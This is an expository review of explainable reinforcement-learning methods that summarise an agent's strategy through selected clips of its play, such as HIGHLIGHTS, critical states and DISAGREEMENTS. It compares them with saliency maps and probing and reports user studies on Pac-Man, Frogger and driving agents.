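# Reading a reinforcement-learning agent's strategy from selected samples of its behaviour, and how this compares with saliency maps and probing

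## What there is to explain about a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn it reward. The agent's strategy forms during training, usually in the weights of a neural network, and the people who ran the training may be unable to say what it is. Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to help them find out. Their methods include showing a person a few well-chosen stretches of the agent's behaviour, mapping which parts of the input change its decisions, and testing what information its internal activations carry. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and notes that researchers have not agreed on how to classify them.

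### The vocabulary, in Pac-Man

Much of the evidence comes from one arcade game, Ms. Pac-Man, which many of the papers call Pacman. The player steers Pac-Man through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding ghosts. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari version, where an ordinary pellet earns 10 points and a power pill 50. A power pill also turns the ghosts blue, and while they are blue Pac-Man can eat them for 200, 400, 800 and then 1,600 points. The game suits this research because it depends less on fast reactions than some other Atari titles and allows different strategies, such as hunting ghosts or avoiding them.

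The state is the situation the agent faces at a given moment. For Huber and colleagues' agents, it is the last four frames of the screen, in greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, which gives the network 28,224 numbers as input. Having several frames lets the network detect movement from the differences between them. An action is one of nine joystick settings (eight directions and doing nothing), which the agent holds for four frames before choosing again. The reward is a number the environment returns after each action, by default the increase in the game score.

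The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training searches for a policy that collects the most total reward, so the best action is often not the one that brings the largest immediate reward. For example, an agent may collect more in total by leaving a power pill uneaten until the ghosts come close.

Many agents get their policy from Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. With a ghost just to the left, Q(s, left) should be low and Q(s, right) higher, so the agent goes right. The standard rule for learning these numbers from play, Q-learning, is:

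Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that followed, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how much of that difference each update corrects. Huber and colleagues' agents are deep Q-networks (DQNs), in which a neural network takes the frames as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action.

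A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and the actions the agent takes in them. A clip is a short trajectory that a viewer sees, usually as video. A rollout is one run of the agent in its environment or a simulator of it.

### What weights, scores and raw video leave out

A developer has all of this and may still not know the agent's strategy. Huber and colleagues' network has only five layers, and anyone with the weights file can compute which action it will output for any screen. But the individual weights aren't labelled "ghost" or "corridor", and a list of the network's action for every possible screen would be far too long to read. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019) add in *Summarizing agent strategies* that people struggle to work out a system's behaviour even when they know its design, and that they tend to divide up situations differently from the machine.

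Agents with very different strategies can be hard to tell apart from their scores alone. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler et al., 2023) compared three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. The "blue-ghost" agent averaged about 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps, while the "power pill" agent averaged 1,488 points over 696 steps. Judged only by its score of 944 points, the "fear-ghosts" agent would seem the worst player, but it survived for 6,490 steps, about nine times as long as either of the others.

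The remaining option is to watch the agent play. Amir and Amir (2018) object in *HIGHLIGHTS* that much of an agent's behaviour is uninteresting (their example is a self-driving car stuck in a traffic jam for an hour), and that viewers tire, stop paying attention and miss the moments that matter. Watching also takes a long time. Huber and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps for each of three agents, which at four frames a step and 30 frames a second comes to more than an hour of video in total.

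Watching only the beginning of an agent's play can mislead people about how good the agent is. Amir and Amir showed 40 people the opening stretches of play of several agents and asked which agent was better. One pair should have been easy to judge, since one agent had trained for 2,000 episodes and scored 3,826 points on average, while the other had trained for 200 and scored 2,262. But the opening clips were particularly misleading for this pair. Amir and Amir suspect that the stronger agent took more risks early on, which viewers read as recklessness.

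However long people watch an agent, they see only what it does, not what it responds to. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) showed people videos of an agent playing Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The agent had learned to rely on "hint pixels" planted on the screen. From the video alone, about two thirds of the viewers thought it was following the ball.

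### Behaviour, inputs and activations

The approaches differ in what they show a person. A behaviour summary is a small set of clips of the agent acting, chosen to convey its policy. Amir and Amir's algorithm, HIGHLIGHTS, picks moments when the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own Q-values. These clips show what the trained agent does, whereas a separate group of methods, which Saulières mentions in his review of earlier surveys, traces the agent's behaviour back to its past experiences in training.

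Saliency methods deal with the link between input and output. They produce a heat map of how strongly each part of the screen affects the agent's decision, even when they use the network's inner layers to compute it. Probing deals with the inner layers themselves. A researcher trains a small model, usually linear, to read a chosen concept, such as whether a ghost is near, from the network's activations.

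Behaviour samples, saliency maps and probes can't fully replace one another. A clip of Pac-Man turning away from a ghost doesn't show whether the ghost was the reason. A saliency map may show that the ghost's pixels mattered, but not what the network computed from them. A successful probe shows that the network contains information about the ghost, but not that the policy uses it.

### One decision or the whole policy

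A local explanation accounts for one decision, and a global explanation describes the policy as a whole. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that recommends medical treatment. A local explanation would give the agent's reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient. A global one would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would choose for each. The local explanation usually comes after the decision, while the global one is meant to let people anticipate what the agent will do before they rely on it. Saulières adds an intermediate target, the agent's behaviour over one particular sequence of steps.

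Saliency maps are local explanations, which cover single decisions, while behaviour summaries are global and cover the agent's overall strategy. Probes fit this division less well, since a researcher trains a probe on many states but reads its output one state at a time.

The distinction between local and global explanations is less clear in practice, because someone has to choose which state a local explanation explains. Huber and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed an experiment to measure what saliency maps and summaries each contribute. They could not include a condition with saliency maps alone, because any choice of states to put the maps on would already have been a global decision. They settled for maps laid over clips drawn at random from the agent's play.

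### Four ways to test a viewer

The studies check a viewer's understanding with a handful of tasks, and these do not all measure the same thing.

Amir and Amir showed participants summaries of two agents, with the score hidden, and asked which agent they would like to play on their behalf. Participants earned ten cents each time they picked the better agent, which the experimenters knew from the agents' average scores. But a viewer can choose correctly without understanding either agent's strategy. Some participants explained their choice by saying that one agent had cleared more of the board.

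Huber and colleagues also asked participants to describe each agent's strategy in their own words and to select, from a list of six, up to three objects that mattered most to it. They had trained one agent on the ordinary game score, one on a reward for power pills only, and one on the score with a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it. For the power-pill agent, participants gained a point for choosing the power pill or Pac-Man and lost one for any other object. An outside coder sorted the written answers into 67 concepts, which the researchers merged into 16 groups and marked as correct, irrelevant or wrong. This task comes closest to measuring what one wants to know. Its weakness is that two of the researchers who had trained the agents wrote the answer key in advance, so the key reflects what they thought the agents had learned. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used a more structured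 variant in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asking viewers to rank the components of the reward by the agent's priorities.

In goal identification, people try to tell which goal an agent was trained to pursue, and the reward used in training determines the correct answer. For *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents. One was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and blue ghosts, and a third for every timestep it survived. The fourth lost reward for every timestep it stayed alive, so its best course was to die quickly. Each of 100 participants saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose from the four goals, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. However, identifying an agent's goal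 is not the same as identifying its strategy, and agents can pursue their goals badly. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that their agents sometimes played in ways that made little sense to a person who knew the goal.

The oldest practice in the field is to have people predict an agent's next action. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, for example, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could use saliency maps to predict where Pac-Man would go next. Towers and colleagues think this leaves out much of what needs explaining, because an agent is trained to maximise its total reward over an episode, not the reward from any single move.

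### Performance against self-report

Asking people whether they understood an explanation is easier than testing whether they did. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers rely far too much on such questions, when they consult people at all. (Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers in which only 16 included a user study.) Gyevnar and Towers say that ratings of confidence or clarity record opinions about an explanation, and that these ratings change with the wording of the question and the make-up of the sample. Researchers, they argue, then claim that an explanation succeeded without having tested it on the intended task or audience. They want researchers to measure "actionability", the power of an explanation to change what people do.

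*XRL-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for explanation methods, uses "objective" only for measurements that involve no people, such as how faithfully an explanation reflects the agent, on the grounds that human judges favour simple and persuasive explanations. Gyevnar and Towers use the word for measurements of what people do. The concern about persuasion is a good reason to distrust people's ratings, but a much weaker reason to distrust a test with right and wrong answers, because people who believed a persuasive but false explanation would score lower.

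They sort their tests by use. Debugging means checking an agent before release or investigating a fault afterwards, and teaming means working alongside one.

| Test | What it measures | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action (debugging) | Correct predictions of the agent's next one or more actions | Easy to verify; works in any environment | Hard to run with very many actions; sometimes easy to guess; explains little over long horizons |
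| Goal (debugging) | Correct choice of the overall goal from a list | Easy to measure; holds up when the environment varies | Needs several reward functions, with a description and a trained agent for each |
| Sub-goal (debugging) | Correct prediction of what the agent will try to achieve next | Explains a good deal over long horizons | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual (debugging) | Finding a change to the state that would change the action | Easy to verify; works in any environment | Costly to compute the smallest such change |
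| Task completion (teaming) | Score of the people or agents on a shared task | Generally easy to measure | People may succeed without the explanation |
| Conflict between agents (teaming) | How often teammates disagree or get in each other's way | A practical, real-world problem | Hard to measure |
| Time taken (both) | How long participants need to answer | Easy to measure | Very noisy; speed need not mean effectiveness |

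Each test can also judge only some explanations. A next-action test can't judge an explanation that states the agent's next action, because the explanation gives away the answer. For the same reason, a goal test can't judge a full description of the goal. Sub-goal tests avoid both problems, but researchers would have to label the sub-goals by hand. The list does not include choosing the better agent, which was the task in Amir and Amir's study.

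Gyevnar and Towers illustrate this with an invented grid world and report no experiment, so the case against self-report rests on other studies, which support it fairly well. When Amir and Amir's participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes, they chose significantly better with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that this is because viewers of a short summary cannot know what it left out. In Towers and colleagues' study, confidence broadly rose with accuracy when the explanation was a video from the agent's training. When the explanation was a sentence describing the agent's next action, the 48 most confident answers were right only 20.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

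Gyevnar and Towers would still keep the subjective questions, to help predict whether people will adopt a tool and to check whether their belief matches their performance. A user who is confidently wrong may be worse off than one who had no explanation. Gyevnar and Towers also ask every study to include a "no explanation" condition, to show how well people do through guesswork and bias, and suggest that a plain statement of the next action could serve as that condition. Towers and colleagues tested a sentence of this kind. Participants named the right goal 28.7 per cent of the time from the sentence and 53.0 per cent from the training videos, but rated the two almost equally for helping them understand the goal, at 3.50 and 3.56 out of 5.

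## Choosing clips by how much is at stake

A behaviour summary can show only a few of the thousands of moments in an agent's play. Amir and Amir pick the moments when a wrong action would hurt the agent's results most. In their driving example, which turn a car takes in a city hardly matters if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay.

To measure this, HIGHLIGHTS uses a state-importance score that earlier researchers had used to decide when a "teacher" agent should advise a "student" agent:

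I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The maximum and minimum are over the actions available in state s. If the agent's estimate of total future reward is 10 for its best action and 2 for its worst, the state scores 8. A score of zero means the estimate is the same for every action.

### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS puts the summary together while the agent plays. The user decides how many clips the summary should have, how long each should be and how many simulations to run. Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, from 50 simulations. With those settings, the program works as follows:

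1. The agent takes a step in the simulator, and the program adds the state and action to a running record of the latest 40.
2. The program computes the importance of the new state from the agent's Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five entries, the state goes in. If the summary is full, the state goes in only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring entry, which it then replaces.
4. Ten states later, the program saves the running record as the clip. The viewer therefore sees 29 states that led up to the important one and ten that followed it.
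5. After accepting a state, the program accepts no others for the next 50 states, so that clips don't overlap.

The surrounding states provide context, since a viewer would learn very little from one second of footage of a self-driving car. Working in a single pass saves time and memory, and the program can run during the agent's training. But the enforced gap can make the summary miss a better moment. If a state that scores 6 is included and a state that scores 9 follows 20 steps later, HIGHLIGHTS skips the second state, which also comes too late to appear in the clip of the first.

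A more common problem is repetition. If the most important moments in a game are all narrow escapes from ghosts, a summary of the five highest-scoring states may show nothing else. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which changes step 3 to compare the new state with the summary entry it most resembles. The new state replaces that entry only if it scores higher.

For example, a summary with room for two clips might already hold state A (score 9) and a very different state B (score 5). A new state C scores 8 and looks much like A. The plain version compares C with the lowest scorer, B, and replaces B with C, which leaves two clips of nearly the same situation. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with A and discards C because it scores lower, so B stays.

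This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their lists of features. The variant also has no similarity threshold, so a new state is compared with its nearest neighbour in the summary even if the two are very different. If that neighbour is A, the new state needs a score above 9 to be included.

### The 2018 experiments

Amir and Amir tested both versions by having people choose between pairs of Ms. Pac-Man agents. The three agents had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 episodes, and the 400-episode agent's average score of 2,732 points was much closer to the weakest agent's than to the strongest's. The first experiment had 40 participants and compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. One showed five random clips of the agent's play, and the other showed the first five stretches of play.

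Participants chose the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with either baseline. Their odds of choosing correctly (the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones) were 12.09 times as high as with first-seen clips and 2.38 times as high as with random clips. Amir and Amir follow the convention of calling an odds ratio above 5 a large effect and one between 1.5 and 3 a small one. The advantage over random clips was significant only when participants compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 episodes. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents were too similar for any summary to separate them easily, while the best and worst differed so much that random clips were enough.

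First-seen clips did badly for all three pairs. They made the best agent look reckless and left out the skill that made it good, which was escaping ghosts, reaching the power pills and then eating the ghosts. The HIGHLIGHTS summary showed this skill, as did some of the random summaries.

The second experiment had 48 participants and replaced first-seen clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The odds of a correct choice were 3.06 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 5.15 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time the advantage over random clips held for every pair of agents. The two versions differed significantly only on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 episodes, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker agent get caught by a ghost or the stronger one eat ghosts.

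As in the first experiment, participants' confidence did not match their accuracy in the second. They were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips, but no more confident. Compared with plain HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised both accuracy and confidence on the hardest pair, but only confidence on the easiest pair.

These results are good evidence that HIGHLIGHTS helps people choose between agents in this game. However, the random clips could vary between participants, while each agent apparently had one fixed HIGHLIGHTS summary. The comparison therefore depends on a few sets of five clips, and later work gives some reason to worry about that.

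### Agents with many actions

Amir and Amir point out a weakness in their own score. An agent with many possible actions will usually have at least one terrible option that it would never consider, and that option alone can produce a high score. In their version of the game Pac-Man has at most four moves, so the problem is mild. Huber and colleagues, whose 2021 study added saliency maps to summaries, had agents with nine joystick settings. They subtracted the second-highest Q-value instead of the lowest:

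I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

Suppose the Q-values in one state are 10, 9.5, 9 and 2, so the agent has three good options and one much worse one. In another state they are 10, 4, 4 and 4, so every action but the best is worse by 6. Ranking states by the highest Q-value minus the lowest puts the first state ahead, at 8 against 6. Ranking them by the highest minus the second-highest puts the second state far ahead, at 6 against 0.5, which seems right if the aim is to show moments when the agent's exact choice matters.

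But this score can also miss states where a lot is at stake. If Pac-Man can escape equally well to the left or the right and will die if he goes up or down, the Q-values might be 10, 10, 0 and 0. The gap between the top two is zero, although half the options are fatal. The same would happen wherever two joystick settings both move Pac-Man in the best direction.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, subtract the average Q-value over all actions. Their score measures how much worse the agent would do by acting at random, and it avoids both problems in these examples:

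| Q-values in the state | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest | Highest minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 9, 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

### Critical states

Huang and colleagues call a state critical if this score exceeds a chosen threshold. They also give a definition that needs no Q-values and instead uses the probabilities that many policies output for each action. The entropy of these probabilities measures how evenly they are spread. If the entropy is below a threshold, the policy strongly prefers a few actions, and the state counts as critical. This definition also works for continuous actions, such as a steering angle.

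The entropy rule depends on how the agent was trained. Ordinary training can produce a policy that always picks the same action in a given state, which would make every state look critical. Huang and colleagues used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still doing well, so it favours particular actions only where doing well requires it. They still found the Q-value rule more reliable, because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to look more random than it is.

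To keep the clips varied, the researchers ran each policy for 10,000 steps, took the most critical 10 per cent of states and sorted these into ten clusters. They then showed the most critical state in each cluster. They grouped states by similarity in the network's last hidden layer, so nobody had to design a distance measure by hand.

They also use these states in a way that HIGHLIGHTS was not built for, which is to let a person who knows the task compare the states the agent treats as critical with the ones that really are. If a self-driving car doesn't treat a red light as critical, that is a false negative, and if it brakes urgently with plenty of room ahead, that is a false positive. Either error would suggest that the car has failed to learn something basic about driving, even if its safety record is good so far.

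People noticed some of these errors much more readily than others. In a study with 72 participants, Huang and colleagues built sets of critical states for the game Pong, each with at most one error. Participants trusted the agent much less when it took a wrong action in a critical state. False positives and false negatives did not significantly lower their trust. Participants who saw them were somewhat more inclined to take over from the agent, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.11).

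A second study had 60 participants and used two trained driving policies. The policies crashed at nearly the same rate, about once every 700 steps for the first and once every 640 for the second, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. People who had seen the critical states said they would take control from the worse policy significantly more often. People who had watched a minute of driving, or seen a random selection of states, did not make this distinction. Those who had seen critical states also tended to rate the better policy higher on trust, but not significantly.

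### Common, rare, good and bad moments

High-stakes moments are only one kind of moment worth showing. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, select clips by several other properties, using records that the agent can keep as it learns and plays:

- **Frequency:** the states that the agent visited most often or least often.
- **Certainty:** the states where the agent nearly always took the same action, or where it spread its choices widely. With p(a) as the share of visits in which it took action a, and N as the number of actions, the score is −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N. This is 0 when the agent always does the same thing and 1 when it takes all actions equally often.
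- **Minima and maxima:** the states whose value V(s), the highest Q-value in the state, is no higher than that of any state that has followed them, or no lower.
- **Sequences:** a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows the agent getting out of a bad situation and into a good one.

When a summary is full, the method measures the distance between every pair of clips to decide whether to swap in a new one. It keeps the set with the highest product of its largest and smallest distances, so two near-identical clips count heavily against a set.

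Sequeira and Gervasio tested these criteria on Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps from log to log across a river. One agent played well. A second could see cars from so far away that it became overcautious and often ran out of moves. A third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river and never got across. Participants, who believed the players were human, watched clips of all three and said which ones could reach advanced levels and which needed help. The analysis covered answers from 77 people.

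They then checked how closely people's relative ratings of the three agents matched the agents' actual performance. In the table below, 0 means a perfect match and 1 means the greatest possible mismatch.

| Clips shown | Reaching advanced levels | Needing help |
|---|---|---|
| Four frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Four infrequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Two of each | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Four minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
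| Four maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| One sequence from minimum to maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One clip for each of six criteria | 0.52 | 0.24 |

Clips of frequent states helped people judge which agents could reach advanced levels, but not which needed help. Clips of infrequent states had the opposite effect, and a mixture of the two worked well for both questions. A more varied summary, with one clip for each of six criteria, did poorly on both and left people less confident than any other summary. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that it confused people, and note that half of its clips showed rare situations or an uncertain agent. They conclude that no single criterion works for every agent and every question, and that showing only good or only bad moments misleads people.

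None of the summaries properly conveyed the problem with the agent that avoided water. Viewers thought it needed practice everywhere, but its difficulty was jumping onto the logs. It never died in the river in 2,000 test games, because it stayed out of the water.

### States where two agents disagree

All of these methods summarise one agent at a time, which makes comparing two agents awkward. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, argue that two good agents will probably regard the same states as important and act the same way in them. HIGHLIGHTS summaries of the two agents could then look alike even if the agents behave differently across much of the game.

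Amitai and Amir's algorithm, DISAGREEMENTS, finds states in which two agents choose different actions. One agent, the Leader, plays the game, and at each step the program also checks what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do. When their choices differ, the Disagreer takes over for a few steps (five in Frogger), and the program records where it ends up. The program then rewinds the game to the point of disagreement and continues with the Leader. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game they reach.

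This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many of them are trivial. Two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank each disagreement by how far apart it leaves the agents:

importance = | V(s_L) − V(s_D) |

Here s_L and s_D are the states that the Leader and the Disagreer reach after the few steps. V is the sum of the two agents' values for a state, after each agent's Q-values have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The score is highest when both agents give the same state a high value and the other a low value.

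Amitai and Amir compared HIGHLIGHTS and DISAGREEMENTS summaries in a study with 74 people and three competent Frogger agents, which averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. The HIGHLIGHTS summaries scored each state by the gap in value between the best and second-best actions, as Huber and colleagues had done. People who saw them had trouble picking the better agent. Several thought the best agent was indecisive, which Amitai and Amir trace to a single clip in which the frog hops back and forth between logs. People who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries did significantly better on all three pairs of agents.

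In a second experiment, 45 people tried to match driving agents with traits such as keeping their distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for one of the two pairs of agents, but mostly because of another accident of selection, which can evidently mislead people when a summary has only five clips. The HIGHLIGHTS summary of an agent trained to keep its distance happened to contain only clips in the bottom lane, which the other agent had been rewarded for using.

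DISAGREEMENTS also needs a rewindable simulator and a fixed list of actions. Two policies that output steering angles would almost never agree exactly, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) proposes measuring how far two policies diverge instead, so that the comparison doesn't need a fixed list of actions.

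### Scoring whole trajectories

A score for single states can miss what an agent achieves over a longer stretch. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank entire trajectories. For each state they take the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values and multiply it by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. They then average the result over the trajectory:

I(τ) = average over τ of [ max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) ] × | V(s) / V(s_final) |

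The last term compares the value of the current state with that of the goal state. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five trajectories that this formula ranked highest from an agent's entire training earned an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by the Q-value gap alone selected trajectories that earned 117 and reached the 1,000-step limit, so the craft was probably hovering instead of landing. In Acrobot, a simpler task, the two rankings selected almost equally good trajectories (68.8 steps against 70.0).

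They also checked whether the top-ranked trajectory was a good one. At each state along it, they forced the agent to take a different action from the one it had taken, then let it continue. In LunarLander, every such change lowered the reward for the trajectory chosen by their formula, while some changes raised the reward for the one chosen by the Q-value gap alone.

The LunarLander result depends heavily on the details of the formula. When Clifford F and colleagues rescaled V(s) by its known range instead of dividing it by the value of the goal state, the ranking was hardly better than with the gap alone (121 against 117). They did not run a study with people. Their method is designed to find the agent's best behaviour, and a summary made only of successes would be open to Sequeira and Gervasio's criticism of clips that show only good moments. Clifford F and colleagues acknowledge that the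 method adds little for a fully trained agent, because most of that agent's trajectories are about equally good.

### When the agent's own values are wrong

The main objection to choosing clips by Q-values is that these values are the agent's own estimates. A poor agent may assign similar values to all of its actions in a dangerous situation, which would keep that situation out of its summary. Amir and Amir raise this problem themselves. In their first experiment, people clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips to the alternatives only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the other agents' Q-values may have been less accurate, or that weaker agents had fewer skills to show. In the second experiment, however, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips even for the two weaker agents, so Q-values learned in 200 episodes were evidently good enough to select some useful clips.

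A harder problem arises when the Q-values are accurate but the reward leaves out something people care about. If a car loses no reward for frightening pedestrians, its Q-values will not reflect the difference between passing them closely and giving them room, even with more training.

A reward that is present but badly chosen is easier to detect. The Frogger agent that avoided water gave jumping into the river a far lower value than any other action. The highest-minus-lowest score should therefore be high for states on the riverbank, and the clips would reveal the agent's problem by showing the frog failing to cross. The highest-minus-second-highest score could well miss these states, because the remaining actions may have similar values. Sequeira and Gervasio did not test either score on this agent, but the example suggests that the older highest-minus-lowest score can be better for finding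 what an agent avoids.

Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. DISAGREEMENTS does something similar. It finds states by comparing two agents' actions and ranks them using both agents' values. This helps when one agent has learned something the other missed, but not when the reward leaves something out and both agents were trained on that reward.

Huang and colleagues would leave the agent's choice of critical states unchanged and ask a person to find the mistakes in it. They suspect that an agent with the wrong critical states will fail in unfamiliar situations even if it performs well in training, though they call this an open question. But omissions are hard to notice. Participants in their Pong study reacted strongly to wrong actions and only weakly to missing critical states. With ten clips, a viewer also can't tell whether the red light is missing because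 the agent doesn't treat it as critical or because there was no room for it.

Choosing clips by how often the agent visits each state avoids the problem, because counting visits requires no Q-values. A mixture of common and rare states did well in the Frogger study. But Sequeira and Gervasio's agents received the game as four features with six possible values each, so the same states came up repeatedly. An agent that receives raw pixels may never get the same screen twice. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest using a model to estimate how familiar an input is, but those estimates could also be wrong.

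*Know your Trajectory* forces the agent to change its action and measures the reward it then collects, which is a more direct check on the Q-values. Someone could do the same with a measure the agent was never trained on, such as the distance a car keeps from pedestrians, and select the clips in which a different action would have changed that measure most. This would take many extra simulations, and a person would first have to decide what to measure.

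## Choosing clips from which the policy can be reconstructed

A second approach chooses clips using a model of the viewer, rather than measures of the agent such as importance scores, visit counts and disagreements. Researchers model how a person learns from examples, then search for the clips from which that model best reconstructs the agent's policy. They call this machine teaching because the teacher already knows the policy and looks for examples that will lead a particular learner to it.

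Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, state the problem as choosing a summary T of k examples to maximise:

ρ( π̂(T, M), π )

Here M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy M reconstructs from the summary, and π is the agent's true policy. The function ρ measures how similar the two policies are, for example by the share of unseen states in which they choose the same action.

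The choice of M matters a great deal, and researchers have mostly used two models. In inverse reinforcement learning, the viewer works out what reward would explain the agent's behaviour, then predicts what an agent with that reward would do in a new situation. In imitation learning, the viewer finds the most similar situation in the clips and expects the same action. Lage and colleagues cite psychological research in support of both. People often explain others' actions by their goals, and they also judge new cases by their resemblance to remembered ones.

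### What a detour reveals about the reward

Suppose a delivery robot pays 1 for each step and an extra c for each mud tile it crosses. The viewer knows this but doesn't know c, and watches three clips:

- **A long detour.** The robot walks 8 dry steps when it could have taken 4 steps and crossed 2 mud tiles. If it chose the cheaper route, then 8 ≤ 4 + 2c, so c is at least 2.
- **A crossing.** The robot crosses one mud tile when avoiding it would have taken 4 extra steps. So c is at most 4.
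- **Two dry routes.** The robot takes the shorter of two routes that both avoid mud. This clip adds nothing, because the robot would do the same whatever c was.

After the first two clips, the viewer can predict the robot's route wherever every value of c between 2 and 4 leads to the same choice. The viewer still can't tell whether the robot would cross two mud tiles or walk six extra steps, because the answer changes at c = 3. A clip of that choice would be a good one to show next.

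Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a general version of this reasoning. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as steps taken and mud tiles crossed. The "behavioural equivalence class" of a policy is the set of all reward functions under which that policy is optimal. Each clip narrows the possibilities through inequalities of the form:

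w · (μ_chosen − μ_alternative) ≥ 0

The vector w holds the weights, and each μ holds the expected amount of each feature on a route, with later amounts discounted. In the first mud clip (ignoring discounting), the chosen route has 0 mud tiles and 8 steps, and the alternative has 2 mud tiles and 4 steps. The weights are −c for mud tiles and −1 for steps, so the inequality becomes 2c − 4 ≥ 0, or c ≥ 2 again.

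Checking every possible set of clips would take far too long, so Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), builds a set greedily:

1. It turns every available demonstration of the policy into inequalities.
2. It pools the inequalities and discards any that the others already imply.
3. It picks the demonstration that accounts for the most remaining inequalities, and repeats this until none are left.

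### Copying the nearest example

To model a viewer who imitates, Lage and colleagues treat states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. The actions in the summary spread along these links to predict what the viewer would guess for unseen states. To choose a summary, the program tries adding each candidate state with the agent's true action, recomputes all the predictions and counts the mistakes. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest mistakes and repeats this with the remaining candidates until the summary is full.

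The two kinds of viewer can draw different conclusions from the same clips. Suppose both have seen the long detour and the crossing, and the robot must now either cross one mud tile or walk two extra steps. A viewer who has inferred that c is at least 2 expects it to walk around the mud, but one who looks for the most similar clip may choose the other one-tile map and expect it to cross. This imitating viewer would need more examples of one-tile maps, with detours of different lengths.

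### Driving clips for people who reason approximately

SCOT assumes a viewer who reasons perfectly. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested models of the viewer that allow for imperfect reasoning. It used a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car, in 21,216 possible situations. The car's reward had five features, including distance from the other car, turning and distance from its goal.

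A perfect reasoner needed only one clip, because every other candidate reward would have produced at least a slightly different path in the situation that the program selected. People watching a car can't be expected to notice such small differences. Huang and colleagues therefore modelled viewers who judge a candidate reward by how close its best path is to the one in the clip. In some versions, viewers rule out a candidate if its path is too far away. In others, they only consider it less likely, by a factor of e^(−λd), where d is the distance and λ sets how quickly belief falls. Huang and colleagues measured distance by reward, by the car's physical position, or by whether both paths used the same strategy, such as merging in front of the other car.

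After watching the clips, participants chose which of four paths the car would take in each of six new situations. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and this rating lowered their score if they were wrong. Among the 161 people in the analysis, those who saw clips from the model that measured physical distance and ruled candidates out did best, scoring significantly higher than those who saw the perfect reasoner's single clip (p = 0.025). Most of the other approximate models led to scores little higher than the perfect reasoner's, although they showed more clips. Across the conditions, the number of clips had almost no correlation with people's scores (r = 0.03).

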